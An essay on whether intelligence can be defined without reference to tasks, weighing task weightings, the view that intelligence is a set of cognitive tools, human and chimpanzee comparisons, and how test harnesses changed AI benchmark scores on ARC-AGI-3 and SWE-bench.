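# Can intelligence be defined without reference to tasks?

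## What it would mean to define intelligence without tasks

Intelligence is the property people appeal to when they explain why one person, animal or machine learns, reasons or solves problems better than another. Psychologists have had a practical way to measure it in humans since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful intelligence scale in France, but they have never agreed on a definition. Urbina and Dillon (2024) recount in *Intelligence* that the scale was published before scientists had thought much about the concept. Attempts to define intelligence have relied on particular tests ever since.

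Defining intelligence without tasks would mean saying what intelligence is, and which of two agents has more of it, without first saying what the agents are supposed to be good at. (An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, a crow or a program.) Some writers think this is impossible. They hold that the word "intelligence" covers only the collection of cognitive tools an agent can use, such as methods, pieces of knowledge and mental operations, and that "smarter" is always short for "smarter at these things". Others have proposed definitions meant to hold regardless of the task.

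Anyone can write down a definition, but getting other people to accept it is harder. Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko illustrate this in *Applied Intelligence* with a ten-year-old who may produce an excellent definition of a fair allowance and still fail to persuade her father. The essay *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* recommends that people who mean different things by "intelligence" drop the word and say what they mean. In the essay's own case, that is "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the power to reach goals in many fields without using up many resources. This advice ends some quarrels, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence can be defined without tasks, because one can still ask which domains to include and how much each of them counts.

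The other difficulty is that "without tasks" has several meanings, and a definition can avoid tasks in one sense but depend on them in another.

### Tasks, environments and weightings

A *task* is a problem together with a standard of success. For example, crossing town is a problem, and crossing it for under a pound and crossing it without getting wet are two different tasks. A cyclist will probably do better than a taxi passenger at the first and worse at the second.

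An *environment* is whatever an agent acts on and receives observations from, which for the cyclist means the streets, the traffic and the weather. In formal theories of intelligence, the environment also provides a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximize, so the environment includes the goal. The same streets with a different reward then count as a different environment.

*Performance* is what an agent did on one occasion, and *capability* is what it can do under suitable conditions. A good pianist who stumbles through a sonata on a broken piano has performed badly but is no less capable. Tests record performance, so inferring capability from them requires assumptions. Colvin stated one of these assumptions in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a symposium that the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed in 1921. He equated intelligence with the capacity to learn, and he noticed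 that vocabulary and arithmetic tests mostly show what a person has already learned. They reveal the capacity to learn only if everyone who takes them has had a common opportunity to learn the material.

Even if we judge an agent's capability correctly, we may not have judged its intelligence. *Playing Taboo* gives the example of a man who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. He can now reach far more goals than before, but nobody would call him more intelligent. The essay proposes dividing an agent's power to reach its goals by the resources it uses to reach them.

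A *task weighting* is the importance each task gets when someone combines scores on many tasks into one number. A school that counts mathematics double in the final mark is using one. Informal weightings differ a good deal between communities. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) reviews studies in which Chewa adults in Zambia treated cooperativeness, obedience and social responsibility as important parts of intelligence. It also describes a Kenyan village where people think children have an advantage if they can treat their own parasitic infections with herbal medicines, a skill that Westerners would regard as irrelevant. In San Jose, California, ethnic groups differed in their idea of an intelligent child. Ranking the groups by how closely the parents' idea matched the teachers' gave the same order as ranking them by how well their children did at school. Sternberg and Kaufman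 conclude that teachers rewarded children who had grown up with the teachers' own view of intelligence. This is plausible, but the correlation alone does not establish it.

Weightings also change over time. Raven's Progressive Matrices was meant to depend less on culture than other tests did. On a scale that sets the Dutch average of 1982 at 100, the Dutch average of 1952 was 80. *Can We Define Intelligence* (Cambridge Blog, 2016) calls it absurd to conclude that the average Dutchman of 1952 was close to mental retardation. It argues instead that the Dutch changed their priorities among cognitive problems over those thirty years, and that Raven's tests the logic taught in schools. If this is right, the change in what people valued also changed what they became good at.

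### Three agents and three tasks

Suppose agents A, B and C each attempt mental arithmetic, verbal puzzles and map reading, with a score out of 100 on each.

| Agent | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Maps | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63.3 | 62 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 30 | 41.7 | 45 |

With equal weights, B beats A by 63.3 to 60. With a weight of 0.6 on arithmetic and 0.2 on each of the other tasks, A beats B by 72 to 62, though neither agent's performance has changed. A scores 30 points more than B on arithmetic and 20 points less on each of the other two tasks, so if *w* is the weight on arithmetic, A's lead is 30*w* − 20(1 − *w*) = 50*w* − 20. A leads when *w* is above 0.4, and B leads when it is below.

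A plain average also involves a choice of weights. Suppose a tester sets three arithmetic papers, one puzzle paper and one map paper, and each agent's score is the same on all three arithmetic papers. The plain average over the five papers is 72 for A and 62 for B, the same as under the uneven weighting. Marking a single arithmetic paper out of 300 would also put A ahead. Whoever decides how many items of each kind go into a test, and how many marks each is worth, has chosen a weighting, whether or not they thought of it that way.

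C scores below both A and B on every task, so it comes last under all possible weights. One agent *dominates* another when it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. A ranking of two agents holds under every choice of weights only when one dominates the other. When A dominates C, each term in A's weighted sum is at least as large as the matching term in C's, so A's total cannot be smaller. When neither agent dominates and their scores differ, as with A and B, each is better at some task, and a large enough weight on that task will put it ahead of the other.

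Dominance depends on which tasks are considered. If we add a fourth task on which C scores 95 and the others score 20, none of them dominates C any more.

How often real agents resemble A and B, and how often A and C, is an empirical question, and psychologists of the 1920s emphasized different findings. Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, observed that the child who is best of a thousand at multiplying two-place numbers in his head will not be the best at verbal puzzles. As the tester changes the material from numbers to animals to machines to moral issues, the correlation between scores never reaches 1.00. Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, emphasized how much carries over: when the same people take a second test, the differences among them stay approximately the same. These findings are compatible, because if scores correlate well but imperfectly, changing the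 weights will preserve many comparisons and reverse others, mostly between people who were close to begin with.

Thorndike also wrote that a single measure of general intelligence needs a fair sample of materials and mental operations. Sampling every kind, he thought, will improve the estimate if the tester weights the parts properly, but may make it worse otherwise. He proposed finding the weights by checking how well each part of the test predicts whatever the score is supposed to predict. This is sensible, but it still requires a choice of tasks, because someone has to pick what the score should predict. In Thorndike's example, a twelve-year-old boy's test score would forecast his book-learning rather accurately, his thinking about machines, crops and merchandise less accurately, and his dealings with people perhaps less accurately still.

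### What "task-independent" can mean

Calling a definition of intelligence task-independent may mean that it *names no particular task*. Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems", which Legg and Hutter (2007) include in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, meets this standard. So does the two AI researchers' own definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Boring's 1923 definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure does not, because a test is a particular set of tasks. Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had already warned against defining intelligence solely by the ability to pass the tests of a given scale.

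They may instead mean that the definition *ranks agents the same under every task weighting*. This demand is much stronger, and a definition that names no task can easily fail it. For example, we can't tell from the phrase "a wide range of environments" whether A is more intelligent than B. Terman reports an old version of this complaint in the contribution printed after Thorndike's. William Stern had defined intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life, and Ernst Meumann objected that this definition gives no clue for judging the value of different kinds of adaptation, which means that it lacks a weighting.

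Conversely, a definition can name tasks even though its rankings don't depend on how those tasks are weighted. Suppose we call one agent more intelligent than another if and only if it dominates the other on arithmetic, puzzles and map reading. No choice of weights can reverse a ranking this definition gives, but the definition doesn't rank A and B, because neither dominates the other.

Defining intelligence without tasks could also mean referring only to how the agent works inside. Thurstone came close to this in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, where he defined intelligence as the capacity to inhibit instinctive behaviour while it is still unfinished, and to modify it at that stage by imagining something remote from what is immediately present. His definition includes no list of problems and no score. Rudolf Pintner started with an outward ability, adapting to relatively new situations,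 and then traced it to how modifiable a person's nervous system is.

Defining intelligence by its inner workings avoids naming a task, but it does not by itself give a way to rank people. Thurstone held that a person may be good at holding an impulse back and poor at the analysis that should follow. Comparing that person with someone who has the opposite strengths raises the problem of A and B again, with inner capacities in place of tasks. Intelligence defined this way is also awkward to test. Thurstone insisted that nobody should call a test good without saying what it is good for, and he thought that someone trying to measure pure intelligence would probably have no criterion for judging the test. He was not sure that anyone had ever measured intelligence as such.

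Some definitions mix the senses. Kriuk's self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines a kind of machine intelligence by how few settings a human engineer must choose by hand, which sounds like a definition by inner working. The defining sentence also requires competitive performance across "a diverse distribution of tasks", and such a distribution becomes a task weighting when anyone uses it to average scores.

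### How far existing definitions differ

The 1921 symposium collected the views of fourteen leading investigators. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman put the question to twenty-four more, and sorting the answers took fifty-five categories. Two consecutive chapter titles in Sternberg (1986), *What Is Intelligence*, "Describing the Elephant" and "The Heffalump of Intelligence", suggest that some contributors found the subject elusive. Later readers disagree about how much expert opinion had changed since 1921. Sternberg and Kaufman see continuity, with learning and adaptation prominent both times and a new emphasis in 1986 on metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. Urbina and Dillon suspect that the experts had moved further apart. The 1986 volume left them with the impression that no single task or series of tasks can capture intelligence completely.

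Legg and Hutter's larger collection has 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Hardly any of them names a particular task, so that standard is easy to meet. They differ much more in how they would help someone decide between A and B. Anne Anastasi defines intelligence by what people need to advance in their culture, and Howard Gardner by what their culture values. Sternberg defines it as skill in getting whatever the individual wants from life, be it good grades or a career in basketball. Arthur Jensen points to a general factor running through all types of performance, which would make the choice of tasks matter less. R. R. Gudwin denies that one can consider an intelligent system apart from its environment and its goal. Many of the rest list abilities such as memory, judgement and reasoning without saying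 how to combine them.

Legg and Hutter concede that no definition is objectively the correct one, but they think many of the 71 definitions express the same idea in different words. They identify three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their "wide range of environments" definition combines all three. They later expressed it mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), giving every environment an explicit weight.

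## The argument that intelligence is a set of cognitive tools

Legg and Hutter assume that an agent has an overall degree of success at reaching goals, which a formula can capture once someone has fixed the weights. Other writers doubt that any single property explains an agent's successes. They think an intelligent agent simply has many cognitive tools, such as long multiplication, a memorized street plan, or the ability to read a face.

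These writers mostly state the view in passing, but their remarks add up to an argument in four steps:

1. Whatever an agent achieves by thinking, it achieves with particular tools.
2. Each tool helps with some tasks and not with others.
3. Once we have listed the tools, there is no further ingredient called "intelligence" left to list.
4. So "A is more intelligent than B" can only mean that A has better tools than B for certain tasks.

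A strong chess player knows many openings, recognizes typical positions and calculates several moves ahead. Knowing openings doesn't help her cook. Calculating ahead helps with other games and perhaps with negotiations, but not with telling two birdsongs apart. If someone adds that she plays well because she is intelligent, we learn nothing more about how she does it.

The conclusion is a little stronger than the premises allow. If A had all of B's tools and several more, we could call A more intelligent without saying which tasks we mean. How narrow the tools are also matters, because a tool that helped with nearly every task would be hard to tell apart from general intelligence. Much of the dispute is therefore about how wide a range of tasks the most useful tools help with.

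### Who holds the view

In the short memo *Defining intelligence*, John McCarthy (1983), one of the founders of AI research, called trying to define intelligence "not very fruitful" for AI, because researchers need to identify many intellectual mechanisms and analyse each separately. His examples were tree search (working through possible sequences of moves), pattern matching, learning from experience, communication, logical inference and non-monotonic inference (drawing conclusions that later information may overturn). Programs of the time had only a few of these mechanisms, and he expected researchers to discover more.

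This was advice about how to do research, and McCarthy did not deny that intelligence exists. In the same memo he wrote that psychologists had tried for decades to find separate abilities in people and failed, because a single general factor explained almost all the variance. He didn't know whether those abilities corresponded to the mechanisms of AI. He still tried to define intelligence, writing that an intelligent entity is good at understanding what it observes or is told about its situation, and good at deciding what to do, given its goals. He left "good at" and "understanding" undefined on purpose, and compared them to the charmed quark, which physicists do not define by a measurement either. But "good at deciding" doesn't specify which decisions count or how much weight each should get.

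The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes furthest. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), he accepts the label "intelligence eliminativist", meaning someone who thinks the word picks out no real thing and that we would do better without it. He thinks there is "just a bunch of hacks", and he would instead talk about the ability to achieve goals, which a large set of tools produces. He still says that differences in IQ clearly matter in many contexts.

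The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog Overcoming Bias, defined intelligence as an ability to do mental tasks, "averaged over many tasks". This average lets him say that one agent is more intelligent than another, which Vinding usually considers misleading. But Hanson agrees with Vinding that intelligence is a set of cognitive tools. He thinks evolution filled the brain with useful modules, and that being intelligent means having many good ones, so "there's no one place to improve it".

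In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson supports this argument by comparing intelligence with other fields. He says that in industry, schools and firms, most of the total value of tools comes from the many specific ones, while the few general ones contribute relatively little. He expects the same of the mind, but recognizes that the strength of this analogy depends on whether intelligence differs from those fields. His average also requires weighting the tasks. At one point in the review he weights mental tasks by economic value, which would make a nurse's skill at calming patients a larger part of intelligence wherever hospitals paid more for it.

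In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby proposes as a law that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He argues that evolution got around this by bundling "idiot savants", each gifted in its own domain, such as spatial relations, contagion or emotional expressions. As the bundle grows, it handles more problems well and fewer badly, though some always remain. The essay is short and gives little evidence for the law, which is unlikely to hold for every cognitive tool, since learning to multiply does not seem to make anyone worse at reading faces.

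In AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, argues against a different idea, that advanced AI is a single being with a will of its own. Some AI systems solve geometry problems, others design proteins, and developers can copy and combine them freely, so he describes the whole as a pool of resources. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a pool can contain more or less intelligence. Drexler therefore gives less support to the tool-set argument than his title suggests.

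### Ranking agents by their tools

We can make the view precise by writing T(A) for the set of tools that agent A can use. Then A is at least as intelligent as B if T(A) includes everything in T(B), and more intelligent if it also includes something that T(B) does not. Suppose Ana can do long multiplication, read maps and write sonnets, Ben can do long multiplication and read maps, and Carl can do long multiplication and sight-read music. Ana ranks above Ben. Carl is the only one who can sight-read music and the only one who can't read maps, so we can't rank him against either of the others. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

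Tooby thinks people overlook these gaps because they are thinking of parents and children. It seems obvious that a parent knows everything the child knows and more. If everyone acquired tools in the same order, all agents could be ranked in the same way, each having all the tools of those ranked below it.

If agents acquired each tool independently of the others, hardly any two agents would be comparable. Suppose there are *n* tools and each of two agents, A and B, has an even chance of having each one. For any tool there are four equally likely cases: both agents have it, neither does, only A does, or only B does. A's set includes B's if the last case never occurs, which has probability (3/4)^*n*. Allowing for inclusion in either direction, and subtracting identical sets, which would otherwise be counted twice, the chance that we can compare the agents is 2(3/4)^*n* − (1/2)^*n*. That is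 about 11% with ten tools and 0.6% with twenty, and Hanson thinks a broadly capable system probably needs thousands of modules. These figures exaggerate the problem because real tools aren't independent. People who can do long division, for example, can nearly always multiply. But two agents still can't be ranked if each has even one tool the other lacks.

Different animals are good at different cognitive tasks. An essay in The New Atlantis points out that dogs attend to human tone of voice, facial expression and gesture in ways that chimpanzees cannot, but could never use tools as crows do. It concludes that asking which of the three is the most intelligent isn't really meaningful. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will be similarly uneven, with superhuman ability in some domains, worse ability than humans in others, and surprising errors even where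 it is otherwise insightful.

Dominance depends only on scores, so one system can dominate another without having all of its tools. A pocket calculator beats a seven-year-old at every sum, but it doesn't have her method of counting on her fingers, so we can't rank the two by their tools. We could say that both have the same tool, addition, and that the calculator's is better, but that would identify tools by the tasks they accomplish and so bring tasks back into the definition of intelligence.

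An agent with more tools can also do worse. Tooby describes being halfway up a cliff in the Sierra when his terror of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety. Extra tools guarantee dominance only if the agent uses each one where it helps and ignores it where it doesn't.

### How many tools is long multiplication?

The ranking also depends on how finely we divide the tools. Long multiplication could be one tool or several, including the times tables, carrying and place value. If we count it as one, two pupils who can both multiply will tie. If we count each entry in the times tables separately, one pupil may know 7 × 8 but not 6 × 9 and the other the reverse, and we can no longer rank them. Dividing tools more finely can remove a ranking, but it can't create one between agents who were not comparable before, provided that having a tool means having all its parts. In the extreme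 cases, everyone who thinks is tied if "thinking" is the only tool, and no two people are comparable if each memory is a tool.

None of the writers who defend the view gives a rule for counting the tools. The mechanisms on McCarthy's list differ greatly in size. A programmer can write a simple tree search in a few lines, while communication covers most of what linguists study.

It can even be unclear whether two agents have tools for the same problem. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts realists, who think intelligence is one universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees, with pluralists, who think it consists of many capacities that cannot be compared. Its example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled.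 This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest. A realist can say that ants and humans use different methods for the same problem, planning a path. Pluralists reject this because they think human observers invented the problem of path planning and imposed it on the ant.

The pluralist reply that comparisons are impossible seems too strong. A biologist can release an ant and a small robot at the same distance from a nest and see which gets back first. The comparison makes sense once she has chosen the task, which supports the claim that comparisons depend on tasks.

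Oldenburg and colleagues also recognize that pluralism can make the word "intelligence" uninformative. If any mental strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then every species that has survived is intelligent. Vinding can accept this problem, since he wants to drop the word. Hanson avoids it by asking how well an agent does on average over many tasks.

The word "tool" can also become empty. Vinding calls RNA a tool that built another tool, DNA, which built brain structures that are also tools. If we use the word this broadly, it's hard to see how the claim that intelligence is only a set of tools could turn out false, because a defender could count any missing ingredient a critic proposes as another tool. Hanson's claim that the tools are numerous and mostly narrow could more easily turn out false. He also mentions evidence that could change his mind, such as an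 innovation that suddenly and greatly changed a system's performance, or important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

### Lions, pens and software

Even if we agreed on how to count, we would have to decide whether tools outside the head belong in the set. Tobias Baumann's *Tool use and intelligence* records a debate on this with Lukas Gloor, who was also studying risks from advanced AI. It began with the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." Baumann objected that the advantage comes from weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to produce, and that a human without technology doesn't rule the Earth any more than a lion does. Gloor answered that lions couldn't have used the weapons. Vinding later added that a clever head without arms or legs would lack the tools to escape a lion.

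Gloor then asked whether there was a possible world full of tools tailored to lions, in which the lions made our lives miserable. Baumann said yes, or at least one with tools for chimpanzees or elephants, and Vinding suggested powerful armour for the lions. Gloor also asked what it would mean to tailor a tool to inferior cognitive ability, when the whole point of cognitive ability is to make the most of whatever in the environment can serve as a tool. Vinding replied that cognitive ability can be inferior in many ways, so an app that helps a mathematician with poor social skills will differ from one that helps a charming person who can't do mathematics. This is true, but it doesn't answer Gloor's question. Armour would make a lion more dangerous, but the lion still couldn't pick up an unfamiliar device and find a use for it.

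Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, sorts the tools in Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* into five kinds:

- cognitive tools, such as the brain's processes for recognizing faces
- anatomical tools, such as vocal cords
- physical tools
- cultural tools, such as the ideas and ways of thinking we take from others
- societal tools, such as the manufacturers and delivery companies that let someone get hold of a laptop that nobody could build alone

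If all five count, then a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a pen or receiving ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. Baumann prefers to call the ability to achieve goals "power" and to keep "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability.

Counting only innate tools is too narrow, however, because people learn to read, speak English and do long multiplication, and these skills are among the most useful tools they think with. A more workable rule is to count whatever an agent can take along to a new task. This includes English and knowing how to use a pen, but not a pen left at home. With software, we have to specify what the agent is. A language model that can call a calculator program is a different agent from the same model without it, and we can compare either with a human.

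Vinding claims that global GDP measures a randomly chosen person's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals far better than IQ does. He may be right when comparing people from different centuries. But two people alive today share the same global GDP, so it can't explain why one of them solves problems that the other cannot.

### Choosing tools and making new ones

Suppose two students know the same techniques for solving integrals, but only one usually sees at once which technique will work. They have the same tools but get different results, so either the list of tools is incomplete or an agent's intelligence depends on more than its tools.

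Tooby is aware of the difficulty. He writes that the brain has to identify the problems on which activating each specialist, or combination of specialists, does more good than harm. It also needs common formats so that the specialists can exchange information. He thinks natural selection solved these engineering problems by testing whole bundles of programs on how well they controlled behaviour. A single faculty that did all the choosing would closely resemble the general intelligence that the tool-set argument was supposed to do without.

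A defender can answer that no single mechanism chooses among the tools. Perhaps an agent chooses by many local rules, so that a student who knows when to integrate by parts has learned nothing about when to apologize. This is plausible for familiar situations but less so for new ones, where no local rule has formed yet. In those, an agent needs some way to try out its tools and judge the results, and that would help with a great many tasks.

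Learning raises a similar difficulty, because a list of an agent's present tools describes only what it can do now. If two people have the same tools today but one can learn a new trade in half the time, most of us would call that person more intelligent. Drexler observes that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia may have great expertise but learn nothing.

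In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that new tools come from the whole set of existing tools, including human ingenuity as just one component. He takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers design chips on computers, better chips make those computers more powerful, and the engineers can then run more sophisticated simulations for the next design. This is a good reason to doubt that one mental faculty drives technological progress. But the example doesn't explain why two teams of engineers with identical computers may still produce very different chips.

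Hanson answers the objection more directly. He thinks learning is itself many things, so an AI project could be much better at learning only if it were much better at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds nearly the opposite view. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports Hassabis's argument with LeCun, another leading AI researcher, in December 2025. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that the architectures of brains and today's large AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

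The theoretical point doesn't settle much, because an agent could meet that standard and still take a million years to learn to tie a shoelace. Practical results are better evidence for Hassabis. Since Hanson's review, developers have trained single language models that translate, write programs and answer exam questions, without needing hundreds of separate kinds of learning. That makes Hanson's claim about learning look doubtful. His claim about tools may still be true, since a general way of learning could give a model thousands of narrow tools.

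### Humans and chimpanzees

People who believe in general intelligence usually begin with what humans can learn. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares humans with a peregrine falcon, which can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale, which can dive miles below the surface. Each animal would die in the other's environment. Humans have designed machines that let them fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale, though evolution never selected their ancestors for doing either. The article attributes this to the versatility of human minds.

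No human has an instinct for aircraft design, bookkeeping or organic chemistry, yet humans learn all three and chimpanzees learn none. It would be a strange coincidence if separate tools for each had all improved in the same species. Tasks that look unrelated probably share some mental work, such as planning through intermediate steps. Sorting tools by the visible differences between tasks would miss this overlap.

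Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, disputes the starting point. He writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and apparently beat them at some video games, including ones that involve navigating complex mazes. He finds three main mental differences between individuals of the two species: humans can learn language, have a strong tendency to learn from one another, and are highly cooperative within their own group. These differences led to advanced symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves, neither of which chimpanzees have.

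Vinding also argues that early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn physics as we do, but had no physics. He concludes that most of the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans opened after early humans appeared, through culture. In a passage from his book that Sotala quotes, he imagines a tribe of thirty humans and a tribe of thirty chimpanzees, which he says "rule the Earth about equally little".

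Hanson gives a similar account, in which human ancestors crossed a threshold that allowed culture to accumulate. He thinks the abilities they needed were fairly modest: watching what others do, mapping it onto one's own body, and controlling one's movements finely enough to copy it.

The timing is good evidence that bigger brains alone did not produce physics. It doesn't show that the two species have similar individual minds, because a human child raised in a modern city can learn physics and a chimpanzee raised there cannot. Gloor argued that chimpanzees would not get very far even in a society devoted to making them capable. Hanson concedes that teaching them culture seems hard, despite some remarkable successes. The abilities to learn language and to learn from others, which Vinding himself lists, help with nearly everything people do. We can call them tools, but they are so widely useful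 that it isn't very informative to say that each tool helps with some tasks and not others.

If we rank by tools, the chimpanzee's working memory alone prevents us from placing humans above chimpanzees, which most people would find too strict. A second page on the same website, *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, gives the example of aliens with roughly our level of technology who are better than us at chess and worse at abstract mathematics, or the reverse, and argues that it's still useful to speak of a human level. People do allow such exceptions in ordinary comparisons, but they have to decide which exceptions are minor, and that amounts to a rough weighting of tasks.

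The spacing between levels may also vary from task to task. Vinding quotes a scale that puts chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100, with AI perhaps hundreds of points higher. In chess, the human range looks much wider. On the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player will beat another, an early beginner has about 300 points, the best human rating ever is 2882, and estimates for the best possible machine are around 3600. The gap between the beginner and the best human is therefore about 2,600 points, while the gap between the best human and the best possible machine is only about 700. Vinding admits that chess is a limited game. It may also have an unusually low ceiling, in which case the small gap at the top reflects the limits of the game more than the abilities of the players.

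Gloor accepts that intelligence is more useful in some environments than in others. A lion will eat Einstein, but not necessarily an indigenous hunter who knows how to protect himself from lions. A superintelligent machine in the Stone Age might run out of electricity before it achieved anything. Gloor thinks the advantage is greatest in environments that are lawful and varied, contain many useful tools, and let an agent transfer insights from one problem to another. He can accept all this and still believe that intelligence is one underlying quantity, because its usefulness can vary between environments while the quantity stays the same.

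### Von Neumann's many talents

Gloor also appealed to differences among humans, saying that an average brain could not match John von Neumann's intellectual accomplishments. Vinding agreed, but he thought it a mistake to place accomplishments on a single axis. He doubted that von Neumann would have been any good at taking over the world, and cited von Neumann's reported impatience to start bombing as evidence. He suggested that Putin's or Trump's brain would be a better place to look for that ability. The example shows that mathematical genius doesn't guarantee political skill, but not that von Neumann's gift was narrow within intellectual work.

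Hanson thinks people who admire von Neumann assume that he must have been better in about five core respects rather than in a hundred thousand small ones. Hanson's own account of the brain allows for many small advantages. He argues that most mental tasks use many modules, so people with good modules will tend to do well at most tasks, and a general factor would appear in test scores even if the modules varied independently. Godfrey Thomson had proposed much the same early in the twentieth century. Baumann accepts that the evidence supports a meaningful single measure of human intelligence, and suspects that this measure reflects a collection of correlated modules.

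Vinding compares such a measure to a country's GDP, which predicts a lot although it depends on countless things. The comparison suits Hanson's average better than it suits eliminativism. Economists find GDP useful even though they know that no single substance called GDP makes a country productive. They calculate it by adding up different goods, weighted by their market prices, so two countries that produce different goods can switch ranks when prices change.

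## Why an agent's full set of tools cannot be listed

Economists can list the goods they add up to calculate GDP, but nobody has ever listed all the cognitive tools of a person, or even of a language model, though a developer can read every number inside the model. Four arguments suggest that nobody could. Some are much stronger than others, and even if all four succeeded, they wouldn't be enough to show that "intelligence" has no definite meaning.

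### The uses of a tool have no end

We usually recognise a tool by the tasks it helps with, and people keep finding new ones. In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated a rule about the remainders that powers of whole numbers leave when divided by a prime. For three centuries the rule mainly helped mathematicians prove other things about numbers. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used a generalisation of it to build a method of encrypting messages. Someone listing Fermat's tools in 1640 would have had no reason to include keeping bank transfers secret among the rule's uses.

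This shows that nobody can list all the uses of a tool, but we might still be able to list the tools. A plumber can list all the wrenches in her van without knowing every job she will use them for. The argument therefore also needs the claim that we can tell mental tools apart only by their uses.

That claim is roughly true today. A language model's weights are billions of numbers in a file, and nothing in the file marks which of them do long multiplication. Researchers can trace some of the mechanisms, but they mostly find out what a model can do by giving it problems, so they tend to find tools for the problems they thought of. Yann LeCun makes a related point that humans cannot see their own blind spots. I expect this argument to weaken if researchers learn to read mechanisms directly from the weights.

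### Agents combine tools and invent new ones

Suppose an agent has 20 basic tools, and a procedure is a sequence of one to three of them, with repeats allowed. That gives 20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,420 procedures, and trying one per second would take less than two and a half hours. If procedures can have up to ten steps, there are about 10.8 trillion of them, and trying them all at the same rate would take about 340,000 years.

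Large numbers like these don't by themselves make a list impossible. Most of the sequences are useless, and the 20 tools and the rule for combining them describe the rest, just as a dictionary and a grammar describe English without listing its sentences.

Invention is a more serious problem because it adds tools that were not on the list. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an example from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In a version of the test that let GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, run its own code, it wrote new software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat, one for predicting the patrols, and one for checking its predictions against what it saw. A list of Astra's tools made the day before could not have included the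 patrol program. It could have included "writes programs", but that entry would not have specified which programs Astra would write.

Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no one can predict by scientific methods what science will discover later, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. If tools include pieces of knowledge, then nobody can list the tools humanity will have in a hundred years.

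Popper's argument is convincing for people at the edge of what anyone knows, but not for everyone. A teacher can predict fairly well which methods her pupils will have learned by next summer, because she already knows those methods. The argument is also about the future, so it doesn't settle whether we could list the tools an agent has now. The argument matters most if we count an agent's ability to learn as part of its intelligence, as most people do.

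### A test shows only what its conditions draw out

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's Semi-Private set of games on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls things like the model's memory and tools.

The main difference was in what Astra could remember. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the private reasoning Astra produced before each answer, and condensed long conversations so that it could keep using earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this doesn't explain the gap, which remains when the settings match. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the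 Provider Adapter harness. The scores were 54.8% and 99.9% at "high", and 17.5% and 98.0% at "low".

OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the conversation instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra support the same conclusion.

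It seems more natural to say that Astra, like the pianist at the broken piano, was capable all along and that one harness limited its performance. The only knowledge of the games in the extra memory was what Astra had worked out while playing. One could still say that a model with a better memory is a different agent, just as a model with a calculator is.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some large differences in score between harnesses on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

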